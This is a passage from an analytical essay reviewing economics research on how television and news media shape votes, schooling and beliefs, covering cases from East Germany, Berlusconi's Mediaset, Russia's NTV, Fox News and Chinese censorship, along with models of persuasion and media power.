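In *Mixed Signals from the West*, a 2026 conference poster, Hartmann and Bernini compare the education of 4,453 people interviewed in 1990. They find that access to Western television reduced schooling by 0.41 years and made people 7.3 percentage points less likely to complete upper secondary or higher education.

East German schools taught socialist values along with mathematics, and advancement required some ideological conformity. Hartmann and Bernini argue that Western programs, which emphasized individual freedom and consumption, made pupils value that education less. They also find that former viewers knew more about finance, a subject of little use under socialism, and cared less about intellectual activities.

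A simpler explanation would be that pupils with better programs to watch did less homework. The poster rules out a change in how much people valued leisure, but people can spend their leisure on something more absorbing without valuing leisure more. This explanation would also fit Kern and Hainmueller's results more easily, because the viewers in their study reported more agreement with the regime's ideology, while those in Hartmann and Bernini's study lost interest in schooling partly because of that ideology.

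In the poster's placebo test, people who had finished their education before Western television arrived showed no effect. A permanent difference in schooling between the regions therefore cannot explain the result, but a difference that developed later could. For example, Dresden was a center of technology and culture, and its demand for educated workers may have grown faster than elsewhere.

### Many findings from one pair of regions

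Researchers have used the same gap in reception to explain regime support, emigration, protest, spending, ambition, beliefs about success, hostility to foreigners, violence and schooling. Other chapters of Hartmann's thesis link Western television to concern about pollution, a 0.8 percentage point increase in the Green vote in 1990, fewer marriages and births, and more divorces. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka list further studies of new businesses and of attitudes toward extremist parties.

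Some of these results could easily be due to chance. If Western television had changed nothing and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The number of tests is unknown, because researchers who find nothing often don't publish. Researchers can correct for the number of tests within one paper, but nobody counts the tests across all the papers that use the same map.

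A bigger problem is that the studies are not independent. Nearly all the places without West German television were in two corners of East Germany, both far from the West. Suppose the southeast had some unmeasured characteristic, such as a stronger local identity or a different mix of industries. It could affect emigration, schooling, votes and violence, and all of those differences would correlate with television reception. Each new paper would then seem to confirm the others. Larger samples would not help, because interviewing another thousand people in Dresden would measure the difference more precisely without identifying its cause. Statistical corrections for similarity between neighboring counties solve only part of this problem.

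Researchers usually defend comparing regions with and without Western television by arguing that the regions were alike before television. Bursztyn and Cantoni found no significant differences between the two groups of districts in population density, employment, retail sales or savings, either in 1955 or in 1990. But with only 14 districts, their test could miss differences large enough to matter. In 1990, industry employed 39.5% of workers in the three districts they counted as uncovered and 33.2% in the others, yet that gap was not statistically significant. Western signals also reached parts of each of those three districts, which blurs the comparison.

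Among findings that compare areas with and without Western reception, Bursztyn and Cantoni's result on spending is one of the most credible because it does not depend on Dresden being otherwise typical of East Germany. If Dresdeners were simply poorer or thriftier, they would have spent less on everything. For another regional difference to explain the result, it would have to match how many minutes of advertising each type of product received and then disappear by 1998. However, Bursztyn and Cantoni found no clear effect when they compared only places very close to the reception cutoff.

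Evidence from Greifswald and from the counties inside the Dresden district supports Kern and Hainmueller's finding. For the effects on violence and on attitudes toward foreigners, it is harder to rule out that something else about the southeast explains them. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka combine the two areas without coverage into one group of 25 counties. Estimating the effects separately for the northeast and the southeast would be a harder test, since the two areas share poor reception but have different economies and belong to different states.

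## Mediaset and the slow effects of entertainment television

West German television carried both news and entertainment, so it is hard to tell which one changed its viewers. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's channels showed almost only entertainment, and he had no party to promote until a decade later. If people who received his channels early later voted differently, political messages from the 1980s can't be the reason.

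A broadcaster has a quick effect when people hear a message and act on it while it is fresh. It has a slow effect when it changes traits of the audience, such as skills, habits or interests, and so changes how people respond to messages years later. The escapism that may have reconciled East Germans to their regime would be a quick effect, because it depended on what was on television that evening. Quick effects should fade once people stop watching, while slow effects could last for decades.

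### A network without news

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. Berlusconi got around this limit by having formally independent local stations show the same programs at the same time. He launched Canale 5 this way in 1980, then bought two competing networks, Italia 1 and Rete 4, between 1982 and 1984. The Constitutional Court had already ruled such arrangements illegal, and in October 1984 judges in three cities ordered his transmitters confiscated. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, rescued his networks with an emergency decree.

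In 1985, Mediaset's 1,710 transmitters gave about half the population a good signal. The network reached 87% of Italians in 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990. Durante and colleagues compare towns that had a strong signal in 1985 with towns that got one in the next few years.

In newspaper listings from 1983 to 1987, light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, with almost no news or educational programs. The public broadcaster RAI gave 34% of its time to news and 22% to education. A typical Mediaset channel showed about ten hours of entertainment a day, compared with three and a half on a RAI channel. Critics also rated Mediaset's films somewhat lower than RAI's. Mediaset introduced newscasts only in 1991, when nearly all Italians could already receive its channels.

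Berlusconi announced his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, after corruption scandals had destroyed the coalition that had long governed Italy. Three months later his alliance won the election.

### About one percentage point, in five elections

Durante and colleagues use Olken's method of separating the effect of terrain from that of distance. They also compare towns only within the same electoral district and the same local labor market, an area within which people commute to work. A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 was associated with a 1994 vote share for Forza Italia that was 2.9 percentage points higher without these restrictions and 0.85 points higher with them.

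| Election | Effect of a stronger 1985 signal on the Forza Italia vote (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| 2001 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| 2006 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 2013 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

One standard deviation is about 124 decibels. In Olken's Indonesian data, roughly 100 decibels separated places where hardly anyone could watch a channel from places where everyone could. The table therefore shows approximately the difference between getting Mediaset early and getting it late.

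By 1990, towns that got Mediaset before 1985 had received it for about seven years on average, only about three years longer than the others. Durante and colleagues divide the 0.85 points by those three years and multiply by the average Italian's five and a half years of access. They conclude that Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994 without entertainment television in the 1980s. This assumes that every year of access adds the same amount, although the first year may well matter more than the seventh. The estimate also covers everyone with access, including people who didn't watch, so the change among viewers was probably larger.

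The size of the estimate depends partly on which towns are in the sample. The main analysis leaves out the 2.5% of towns with the strongest signals and the 2.5% with the weakest, since an already excellent signal can't get usefully better. In a 2017 draft, Durante and colleagues also report results for all towns. With every town included, the effect falls to 0.5 points in 1994 and is no longer statistically significant in 2001. Capping the extreme signals instead of dropping those towns gives 0.7 points for 1994. The effect on Forza Italia appears in most versions, but one point is toward the upper end of the estimates.

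### The youngest and the oldest viewers

In surveys from the Italian National Election Study, which interviews voters around each national election, a signal one standard deviation stronger made respondents 2.8 percentage points more likely to have voted for Forza Italia. That is three times the estimate from election returns, though the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.2. The survey analysis also compares people across whole provinces, which are much larger than the districts in the main analysis, so regional differences may have inflated the estimate.

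The effect was 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. Durante and colleagues found no significant effect on anyone in between. They say that children and retirees watched the most television, but their figures only partly support this. In 1983 people aged 10 to 24 watched for 3.1 hours a day and those over 55 for 3.0 hours, and the two groups had almost the same share of heavy viewers. If viewing time fully explained the age pattern, teenagers should have changed about as much as people over 55. Either something else made the youngest and oldest viewers more susceptible, or the pattern is partly noise from dividing one survey into five groups.

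The 2017 draft also found a larger effect among less educated people, at about 4.3 points compared with 1.6 for the rest.

### Test scores, civic life and simple language

The proposed explanation for the children is that entertainment television left them with weaker skills and less interest in public life, which made populist politicians more appealing to them as adults. Populists claim to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving political class.

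One of two sources of evidence on skills is a 2012 test of literacy and numeracy that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gave to 4,598 Italian adults. Among those who were under 10 in 1985, a Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger lowered numeracy by 16.8 points and literacy by 12.6 points, or about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. The national average for numeracy was 253. People who were older in 1985 showed no significant effect. The margins of error are wide. The numeracy loss could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points, and the literacy result falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

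Military records cover far more people, because the army tested nearly all Italian men at about 18. Durante and colleagues have scores for 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978. A stronger signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. It had more effect on the lowest scores, raising the share of men who scored too low to serve by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points from a base of 2.4%. These results may understate the harm to younger children, because the test was partly a personality questionnaire and some of the men were already 11 or 12 in 1985. Still, the OECD figures are probably too high, given how small the average effect is in such a large sample.

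Research in other countries makes it plausible that Mediaset had some effect on viewers' skills. Durante and colleagues cite a similar natural experiment in Norway, where children with access to entertainment television later did worse on military tests and got less education. They also cite an American study that found television slightly raised children's test scores in the 1950s. They think the results differ because of the programs, since educational television can help children while light entertainment takes time from reading and study.

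A stronger signal also reduced civic engagement among people who were under 10 in 1985. It lowered the share interested in politics by 15 percentage points and the share belonging to any association by 10 points. In the whole sample, about 36% were interested in politics and about 36% belonged to an association.

Census counts of voluntary associations fit this explanation less well. Towns that got Mediaset early had about as many associations as other towns in 1981, but by 1991 they had fewer per person than comparable towns. The children in question were at most 15 in 1991, too young to have run many associations. Either adults also withdrew from civic life, which the survey does not clearly show, or something else kept the number of associations lower in those towns.

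Durante and colleagues tested whether Berlusconi's language was simpler than his rivals'. They scored 34 party manifestos on a readability index from 0 to 100, based on word and sentence length, with higher scores for easier text. Forza Italia's manifestos scored about six points higher than the others. The researchers also transcribed 55 hours of politicians' television appearances and found that Berlusconi used a larger share of common words. Beppe Grillo, the comedian who led the new Five Star Movement, had a similarly simple style.

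In 2013, early access to Mediaset no longer helped Forza Italia, but it raised the Five Star vote by 0.5 points. Both parties were populist, though they disagreed about much else and Five Star was very critical of Berlusconi. In the election surveys, a stronger signal made people 6 points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote and 4 points more likely to say that immigrants take jobs. It had no significant effect on their views of abortion, same-sex couples or unmarried couples. This is good evidence that Mediaset did not simply make its viewers more conservative.

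There is much less evidence that weaker skills led to populist votes. No dataset records childhood television exposure, numeracy and votes for the same people. Durante and colleagues show that Forza Italia and Five Star did better in towns with less education and fewer associations, and that these were also the two parties that gained from early Mediaset. But the comparison covers only eight parties and groups of parties. Durante gives a slightly different account in *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (American Economic Association, 2019), saying that television popularized a simple way of speaking, which helped the parties that spoke the same way. People could come to prefer that style without becoming any worse at reading or arithmetic.

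### Rival explanations

Berlusconi probably did not place his transmitters where people were already likely to support him, because he mostly took over ones that local stations had already built, and he did so years before he thought of entering politics. Signal strength in 1985 was also unrelated to votes for the main parties in the five elections from 1976 to 1992. Towns with a stronger signal were slightly richer and better educated, and the study controls for both.

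Durante and colleagues also made two stricter comparisons. In towns of fewer than 10,000 people, which were hardly worth targeting, the effect was 0.9 points. It was between 0.6 and 0.8 points when they compared neighboring towns that would have had about equally strong signals over flat ground, but only one of which had good reception. Selective placement is therefore a poor explanation for the effect. But since the transmitters came from local stations, some of the early towns probably had private television before Berlusconi arrived, and the estimate may include its effects too.

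Early viewers might instead have voted for Berlusconi because they knew him better or were grateful for the programs. Familiarity is easy to dismiss, since over 90% of Italians knew who he was in 1994 and early access made no difference to whether they did. Gratitude is harder to rule out. In a 1993 poll that asked who had done most for Italy, people with a stronger signal were 7.5 points more likely to name Berlusconi, but with only 519 respondents the true difference could be anything from −6 to +21 points. In later surveys, a stronger signal raised his average rating by 0.08 on a ten-point scale, which is not statistically significant. But these surveys could easily miss enough goodwill to explain the votes. If 2.8% of people switched to Berlusconi and each rated him four points higher, the average would rise by only 0.11, which is well within the margin of error.

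For older viewers, Durante and colleagues favor a different explanation, which is that people who got used to watching Mediaset for entertainment later watched its news, which favored Berlusconi. Among people who were 55 or older in 1985, a stronger signal made them 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset after 1991. For those who were children in 1985, the estimated effect is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so slanted news may have influenced some of them as well.

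The two groups' shares of the electorate changed over time, and so did their contributions to Mediaset's influence. In 1994, about 3% of voters had been under 10 in 1985, while 21% had been 55 or older. When these shares are multiplied by the estimated effects, the older group accounts for about nine-tenths of Mediaset's influence in 1994. By 2006, many of the older voters had died and more of the children had reached voting age, so the younger group accounted for over half. Mediaset's total influence hardly changed between the two elections.

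The children's weaker skills had very little to do with Berlusconi's first victory, because most of them were too young to vote. On these figures, early access helped him in 1994 mainly through people who had spent three years watching his news.

### What happened when new channels arrived

*Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) used Italy's change from analog to digital television to test whether slanted news was persuading older viewers. If it was, Berlusconi's support should have fallen when those viewers stopped watching it.

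Before the government switched off analog signals, Italians without satellite mostly watched seven national channels. Berlusconi owned three of them and, when he was prime minister, also chose the main executives of RAI's three. The switch-off took place area by area between 2008 and 2012, and the number of free national channels grew tenfold. From October 2008 to May 2013, the share of early-evening viewers watching the old channels fell from 86% to 66%.

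Piedmont's western provinces switched in autumn 2009 and its eastern ones in autumn 2010, with a regional election in between, in March 2010. The switch dates depended on transmission equipment from the 1950s, so politicians had little room to choose them. Barone and colleagues compared how the vote for the Berlusconi coalition's candidate had changed since 2005 in 1,206 towns on either side of the boundary.

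In their main estimates, the coalition lost 4.5 to 7.1 percentage points more in the west than in the east. About 40% of eastern households had already switched to digital television voluntarily, which shrinks this difference. Barone and colleagues therefore divided two of their lower estimates, 3.3 and 4.5 points, by the remaining 60% to get an exposure effect of 5.5 to 7.5 points. The coalition's 2010 candidate won by less than half a point, so he could have lost if the east had switched earlier.

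The paper also calculates that digital television dissuaded 20% of the viewers who switched to it from voting for Berlusconi's candidate. This figure needs correcting because it should be based on the people who would otherwise have voted for his candidate, about 54% of voters, but the paper divides by the other 46%. Dividing by 54% gives a dissuasion rate of 17%, or about 9% of everyone who switched.

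The loss was about 2 points larger in the towns with the most residents aged 64 or over and in the towns whose residents were least educated. It did not depend on the share of young people or on average income.

Viewers watched less news instead of switching to a rival source. By December 2010, digital news channels had only 0.8% of the audience, while the share of all-entertainment channels had grown from 1% to 11%. Barone and colleagues found no sign that viewers replaced the news they missed with newspapers or the internet.

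Barone and colleagues explain this with a model in which the news reports a candidate's quality, q, plus a constant slant, s. A careful viewer eventually learns how large s is and subtracts it. A less careful viewer fails to subtract a fraction λ of the slant, and so keeps overrating the candidate by λs, however many years pass. Each election brings a new q to judge, so viewers who stop watching the news no longer have a slanted report to mislead them. This would explain how the slant still influenced votes after some 16 years, although Italians knew who owned the channels.

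The study's main weakness is that Piedmont has only eight provinces, and just two switched before the election. Anything else that hurt the candidate in those two provinces that winter would look like an effect of television. He came from the Northern League, an ally of Berlusconi's party, and might have been less popular in the west for reasons unrelated to television. Barone and colleagues found no similar gap in earlier regional elections, or in the European election of June 2009, a few months before the switch. A comparison with neighboring Liguria, which switched later, also showed a loss of 2.5 to 4.7 points.

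It is also unclear where the lost votes went, since no other party systematically gained them. Barone and colleagues suggest that Berlusconi's older supporters stayed home, citing turnout that was about 3% lower in the western towns with the most elderly residents than elsewhere in the west. But their coefficients imply that turnout in those towns was about the same as in similar eastern towns, which is the comparison that would show an effect of digital television.

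### Why one effect lasted and the other did not

Early access to Mediaset helped Berlusconi for at least 14 years, while he seems to have lost votes within six months of viewers leaving his news programs. These findings are compatible because Durante and colleagues estimate the effect of a few extra years of entertainment in the 1980s, whereas Barone and colleagues estimate the effect of losing slanted news in 2009, after everyone had had Mediaset for about two decades. The viewers in the 2009 study kept watching light entertainment, often the same shows, so leaving the news could not have undone whatever effect entertainment had had on them.

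The effect on older viewers could easily have been both lasting and reversible. If entertainment gave them the habit of watching Mediaset, its news could have persuaded them again before every election. The difference in their votes would then have lasted as long as the habit, even if each broadcast influenced them only briefly. Forza Italia's advantage had disappeared by the 2013 election, the first national one after the switch to digital television was complete. This fits the explanation, but the timing is weak evidence because by then most of the older viewers had died and Five Star was competing for populist votes.

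The elderly voters in the two studies were mostly different people. Someone who was 55 in 1985 was 80 in 2010, and most of the elderly residents in the Piedmont study had been in their forties or early fifties when Mediaset spread. Durante and colleagues found no significant effect of early access on people of that age. Both groups were old while Mediaset's news was on the air. Older Italians were the most likely to watch television every day, which alone may have exposed them more to Mediaset's slant. Durante and Knight, in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that viewers switched news programs when the slant of public television shifted, so viewing habits can change.

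The effects on children are more likely to have lasted. In 2012, people from towns with early Mediaset who had been under 10 in 1985 still scored lower in numeracy at ages 27 to 36, although everyone had received the same channels for over 20 years. Watching different television as adults would not make up for the reading or schoolwork they had missed. Their politics may have changed more easily than their skills, since voters in early-Mediaset towns no longer favored Berlusconi in 2013 and leaned toward a party that opposed him.

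## What changes when the audience has a rival source

When Piedmont's viewers got many more television channels, Berlusconi's coalition lost votes, although almost nobody switched to a rival news program. A competitor can evidently weaken a dominant broadcaster just by drawing viewers away. It can also let people compare two accounts of the same events, which is impossible under a monopoly. In theory, this comparison is a strong check on a slanted source, but only if people make it.

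### Discounting a known slant

Suppose the harvest is good in half of all years, and the state radio announces a good harvest every year. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the announcement and should still put the chance of a good harvest at 50%. Now suppose the radio tells the truth in good years and lies in one bad year out of five. Over ten years it announces a good harvest six times and is right five times, so a listener who knows this should be 83% confident on hearing the announcement.

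Economists call a listener who reasons this way rational. The station can't mislead such a listener on average, but this assumes the listener knows how often the station lies, and someone with no other source has little evidence of that.

A sender can benefit from persuasion even when the audience fully understands its motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she acquits everyone if she has no evidence and convicts 30 if she has perfect evidence. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict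 them all.

She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicting is still a reasonable response to what she sees. But she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

The judge's prior beliefs limit how far the prosecutor can sway her. If only 10 defendants in 100 were guilty, the prosecutor could win at most 20 convictions, by flagging 10 innocent people along with the 10 guilty. Even an ideal persuader therefore does better with an audience that already partly agrees, as Nazi radio did.

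### Why omission is harder to discount

The prosecutor in this example must report whatever the investigation finds. Broadcasters are under no such obligation, and they can leave things out.

Listeners can check a false report against experience, but they have nothing to check when an outlet omits a true one. Prat (2018) bases the model of media influence in *Media Power* on this difference. In the model, every outlet receives a very large number of true news items, each favorable to candidate A or candidate B. An owner who wants A to win broadcasts only the items that favor A.

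Suppose B is the better candidate and 60% of all items favor B. A voter follows four outlets equally, and one of them belongs to the biased owner and runs only items that favor A. The other three report honestly, so 60% of their items favor B, but those make up only 45% of everything the voter hears. If the voter remembers many items and doesn't suspect any bias, the voter will choose A, even though every item was true.

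Selective reporting depends on voters not knowing how much the outlet left out. If they knew that each outlet had received 100 items and this one had broadcast 40, they could work out that it was biased. A rival source can show them what is missing. East Germans with Western television saw the protest marches of 1989 and saw that their own state media did not report them.

It may be getting harder to notice when an outlet omits a story. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes how online outlets use data on individual readers to tailor the news each one sees. A story that one reader never sees may therefore still be shown to another reader of the same outlet.

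### When senders compete

Suppose that in the courtroom example the defense can order tests too, and the judge sees every result. In each of the 60 flagged cases the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so a little evidence is enough to change the verdict. The defense orders a test that proves guilt in one of the 30 guilty cases and is inconclusive in the other 59 cases. Only 29 of those 59 defendants are guilty, so innocence is now slightly more likely than guilt. The judge acquits all 59, and convictions fall from 60 to one.

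The prosecutor would then want a more revealing investigation, and the defense would want to respond to it. As long as the judge has any doubt about a case, one side can gain by adding evidence. Both sides stop only when she knows who is guilty, and she then convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, explain that competition never leaves the audience strictly less informed than collusion would, provided that each sender can add just enough information by itself to reach any better-informed outcome the senders could reach together, whatever the others have revealed. Senders can add information but can't take away what others have revealed. If the senders as a group would gain from a better-informed audience, at least one of them would gain individually and could supply the missing information alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian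 persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, likewise find that more competition tends to produce more information when every sender can design any test it likes.

Without that condition, competition can make people less informed. In an example from the same work on competition, two drug companies can each test only their own drug, and each drug has a one-in-five chance of being good for a given patient. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be good. If neither company tests, each sells to 25% of patients. If both test, each sells to 34%. But a company that tests alone usually finds that its drug is no good, so on average its sales fall to 20% and its rival's rise to 40%. So neither company tests, although a merged company would have tested both drugs.

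More rivals can help the audience even when each can disclose information only about itself. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who compete for one customer by disclosing the quality of their own proposals. In the model, each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and approaches full disclosure when there are very many.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment comparing one sender with two who revealed information in turn. Two senders revealed more in total than one did, and the people receiving the information earned more. But the two senders did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted they would.

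Rivals also make it more expensive for a politician to suppress a damaging story. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Prat, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which the politician must compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up. If a scoop is worth $1 million, silencing three outlets costs $3 million and silencing 30 costs $30 million, and a single refusal is enough to let the story out. In countries where the five largest newspapers had less than 75% of readers, the most senior elected politician lasted about five years in office on average, compared with more than ten where they had a larger share. This correlation doesn't establish which came first, since a leader who stays in power for a decade has time to help friendly owners buy up the press.

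### Attention share

The courtroom results assume that the judge sees all the evidence. Voters see only the evidence in the news they watch and read, so the number of outlets in a country may be a poor measure of how many sources a typical person uses. Prat therefore starts with individuals and defines a source's attention share as the portion of a person's news time spent on it, averaged over everyone.

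Prat illustrates this with a country of 20 million people. Half get all their news from one channel, TV1. Another 5 million split their time equally between TV2 and a newspaper, and the last 5 million split theirs equally among TV2 and three other sources.

| Source | Audience | Attention share |
|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 10 million | 50% |
| TV2 | 10 million | 18.75% |
| First newspaper | 5 million | 12.5% |
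| Each of the three other sources | 5 million | 6.25% |

The two channels have equal ratings, but TV1 is in practice the only broadcaster for half the country, while TV2 is one of several sources for everyone who watches it. Standard measures of competition count each channel's audience, so they would not show this difference.

Prat's power index converts attention share into potential influence over an election. Let a be the attention share of an owner who wants candidate A to win, and let σ be the share of true news items that favor candidate B. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one item at random and votes accordingly. That item favors B only if it comes from another source, which has probability 1 − a, and if it is good news for B, which has probability σ. B's vote share is therefore (1 − a)σ, and B needs σ to be at least 1 / (2(1 − a)) to win. With honest reporting, B would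 have led A by 2σ − 1. The largest lead that the owner can overturn is then

Π = a / (1 − a)

An owner with 20% of attention could overturn a lead of 25 percentage points, enough to hold a candidate who deserved 62.5% of the vote to a tie. TV2 could overturn a lead of 23 points, and TV1, with 50% of attention, could overturn any lead.

These are upper bounds because Prat chose assumptions that maximize a source's power. He assumes that voters don't suspect bias and never abandon a biased source, and that the owner cares only about the election result, not about profit or reputation. The bounds also depend on how much voters remember. If they remember a great many items instead of one, a source has no power unless at least half of voters use it, because everyone else is well informed.

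A 2015 draft of *Media Power* applies the index to American survey data from 2012. The most powerful owner was News Corp, which controlled Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. It could in principle have overturned a 22-point lead, enough to reverse almost every presidential election.

For a more realistic estimate than the worst case, the draft assumes that only some voters are naive and the rest see through any slant. It estimates the naive share from research on Fox News in the 2000 election, which found an effect of at most 0.7 points on the Republican vote. This implies that 8.5% of voters are naive and that News Corp has about a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election.

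Such estimates depend heavily on which study supplies the starting figure. Prat also reports that a larger estimate of Fox News's influence implies that over 80% of voters are naive, though the draft's own formula appears to give about half. Both figures are many times higher than 8.5%, so the index is much better at ranking sources than at measuring how many votes they control. The ranking barely changed with the assumptions, and television companies ranked highest under all of them.

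Kennedy and Prat (2019) extended the work to 36 countries, using surveys of 72,000 people. In every country, at least one organization had an attention share of 8% or more, according to a Columbia Business School summary. If a quarter of voters were naive, such an organization could swing up to 2% of the vote. The surveys did not measure how long people spent with each source, so Kennedy and Prat assumed that someone who used three sources gave each a third of their attention. Older people, people on low incomes and people who had not been to college tended to use fewer sources, which makes them easier for any one source to influence.

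The index also leaves open who holds the power when one service selects from the reporting of others. Prat's 2015 draft treats news aggregators as sources in their own right because whoever controls the selection can favor one side. AI tools make similar selections. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, Nielsen (2026) finds that these tools concentrate their references on a few news brands far more than search engines or social media did in British data from 2017.

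### One independent channel in Russia

In Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, the main state channels backed Unity, a party that allies of the government had founded a few months earlier. NTV, the only national channel outside government control, belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, who supported the opposition. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, largely through transmitters that once carried a Soviet educational channel, so its reach had little to do with politics in 1999.

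*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared voting in places with and without NTV. The version published in 2011 reports that the channel lowered Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, a large effect given that Unity won about 23% nationally. NTV also raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

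The researchers also had a survey that asked people a month before the election how they intended to vote, and afterward how they had voted. Among people with the same earlier intentions, NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition. This makes it less likely that they just chose a channel they agreed with, though someone whose mind was already changing might have started watching NTV during that month.

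NTV had less effect on people who used other sources of political news or knew more about politics, and more effect on retired people, who watched more television. Prat's approach predicts this pattern, since a source should matter most to the people who give it most of their attention. The opposition's channel, like the government's, was therefore most persuasive where it had the least competition.

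The effect may be so large partly because Unity was new, and few voters can have had firm opinions about it. Germans were similarly undecided about the Nazis in 1930, when radio seems to have had its largest effect on votes. NTV was also slanted, so the study shows that a second slanted source can counteract the first, which helps voters but doesn't guarantee that they form accurate beliefs. Breaking a monopoly doesn't always hurt the government, either. West German television reached East Germans without hurting the East German government.

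### Fox News among many channels

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, when viewers already had three national networks, CNN and a choice of newspapers. It is the standard example of a slanted source entering a competitive market.

Local cable companies decided whether to carry the new Fox News channel, and by November 2000 it was available in about 20% of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns and argued that, after controlling for differences between them, which towns had the channel was largely accidental. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. A shift of that size could easily have decided the presidency, because George W. Bush won it by taking Florida by 537 votes out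 of about six million.

The effect on those who watched is much less certain. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. A later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline estimate of 4% to 8% and adds that part of the effect may have come from getting nonvoters to vote.

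NTV's coverage effect was more than ten times that of Fox News. Competition probably explains some of the difference, but the two countries also differed in how established their parties were and in how many people watched the channel. The wide range of estimated effects on individual viewers suggests that rivals limited Fox News's influence mainly by keeping its audience small. There is much less evidence that access to other channels protected its viewers from persuasion.

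Later research supports this reading. Viewers who flip through channels tend to stop at low numbers, and cable companies assigned Fox News different numbers in different places. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu) used these differences as a natural experiment. Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

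They then used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without Fox News. They confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000 but found that it grew quickly afterward, as the audience expanded and the slant became more conservative. They calculated that removing the channel would have lowered the Republican vote share by about half a point in 2000 and more than six points in 2008. The 2008 figure relies on many more assumptions than the comparison of channel positions, including that nothing else about the news would have changed.

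If that growth is real, it counts against DellaVigna and Kaplan's suggestion that the original effect might be temporary. When a channel is new, rational viewers don't yet know its slant, so they may take its reports at face value at first and then learn to discount them. Eight years should have been long enough to learn that Fox News was conservative. Some viewers may have learned to discount the old slant just as the channel increased it, but the Italian evidence also suggests that people can keep underestimating a slant for many years.

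Competition for viewers did not pull Fox News toward the center either. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that the channel would have attracted its largest audience with a much more centrist slant. An owner willing to give up some viewers can evidently keep a strong slant in a competitive market. In their model, cable news increases political polarization by about as much as it actually rose in the United States over this period. This result depends on viewers preferring news that agrees with them.

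### Leaving a channel when its slant moves

Prat's index assumes that people stay with a source after it becomes biased. Italian public television offers a test of this assumption, because Berlusconi gained influence over its news when his coalition replaced the center-left in 2001. He already owned Mediaset, so viewers who disliked the change could not avoid his influence by switching to commercial television.

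Durante and Knight compared how much time news programs gave to politicians of each side before and after the change of government, and used surveys to find which news programs people preferred. Public television moved to the right. In response, some viewers on the right moved toward the public channels that had become closer to their views, while some on the left moved to RAI's third channel, which had stayed on the left.

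This switching reduced the change in what people heard, so an estimate based only on broadcast content would exaggerate the new government's influence. But Prat describes those who switched as a minority. They also tended to be people who disagreed with the channel they left and were already hard to persuade. Those who stayed either liked the new slant or did not mind it enough to switch. If a rival draws away only a broadcaster's critics, the broadcaster converts fewer people but can still reinforce the views of those who stay, and the two audiences may end up further apart.

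### Access without attention

Domestic sources dominate for Chinese internet users, who can reach foreign news only with software that gets around the government's blocks. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet.

Nearly half of these students never used their free access, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites, so the foreign press's share of their attention stayed at roughly zero. Free access alone had no measurable effect on what they knew or believed about politics.

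Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about recent stories on foreign sites. These students began reading the sites and continued after the payments stopped. They learned about events that domestic media had censored, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their roommates learned only a little from them, so a few curious readers would not have been enough to inform everyone else.

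The students kept reading foreign news, which suggests that they had not been avoiding it out of firm loyalty to the government. They probably hadn't known what they were missing, and people who have never seen the omitted stories have little reason to search for them. But these students attended elite universities, and people with less education or less free time might have responded differently.

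Fox News viewers in 2020 could also watch CNN, but most chose not to. In *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) recruited 763 regular viewers and offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week during September. They used quizzes to check that these viewers were watching.

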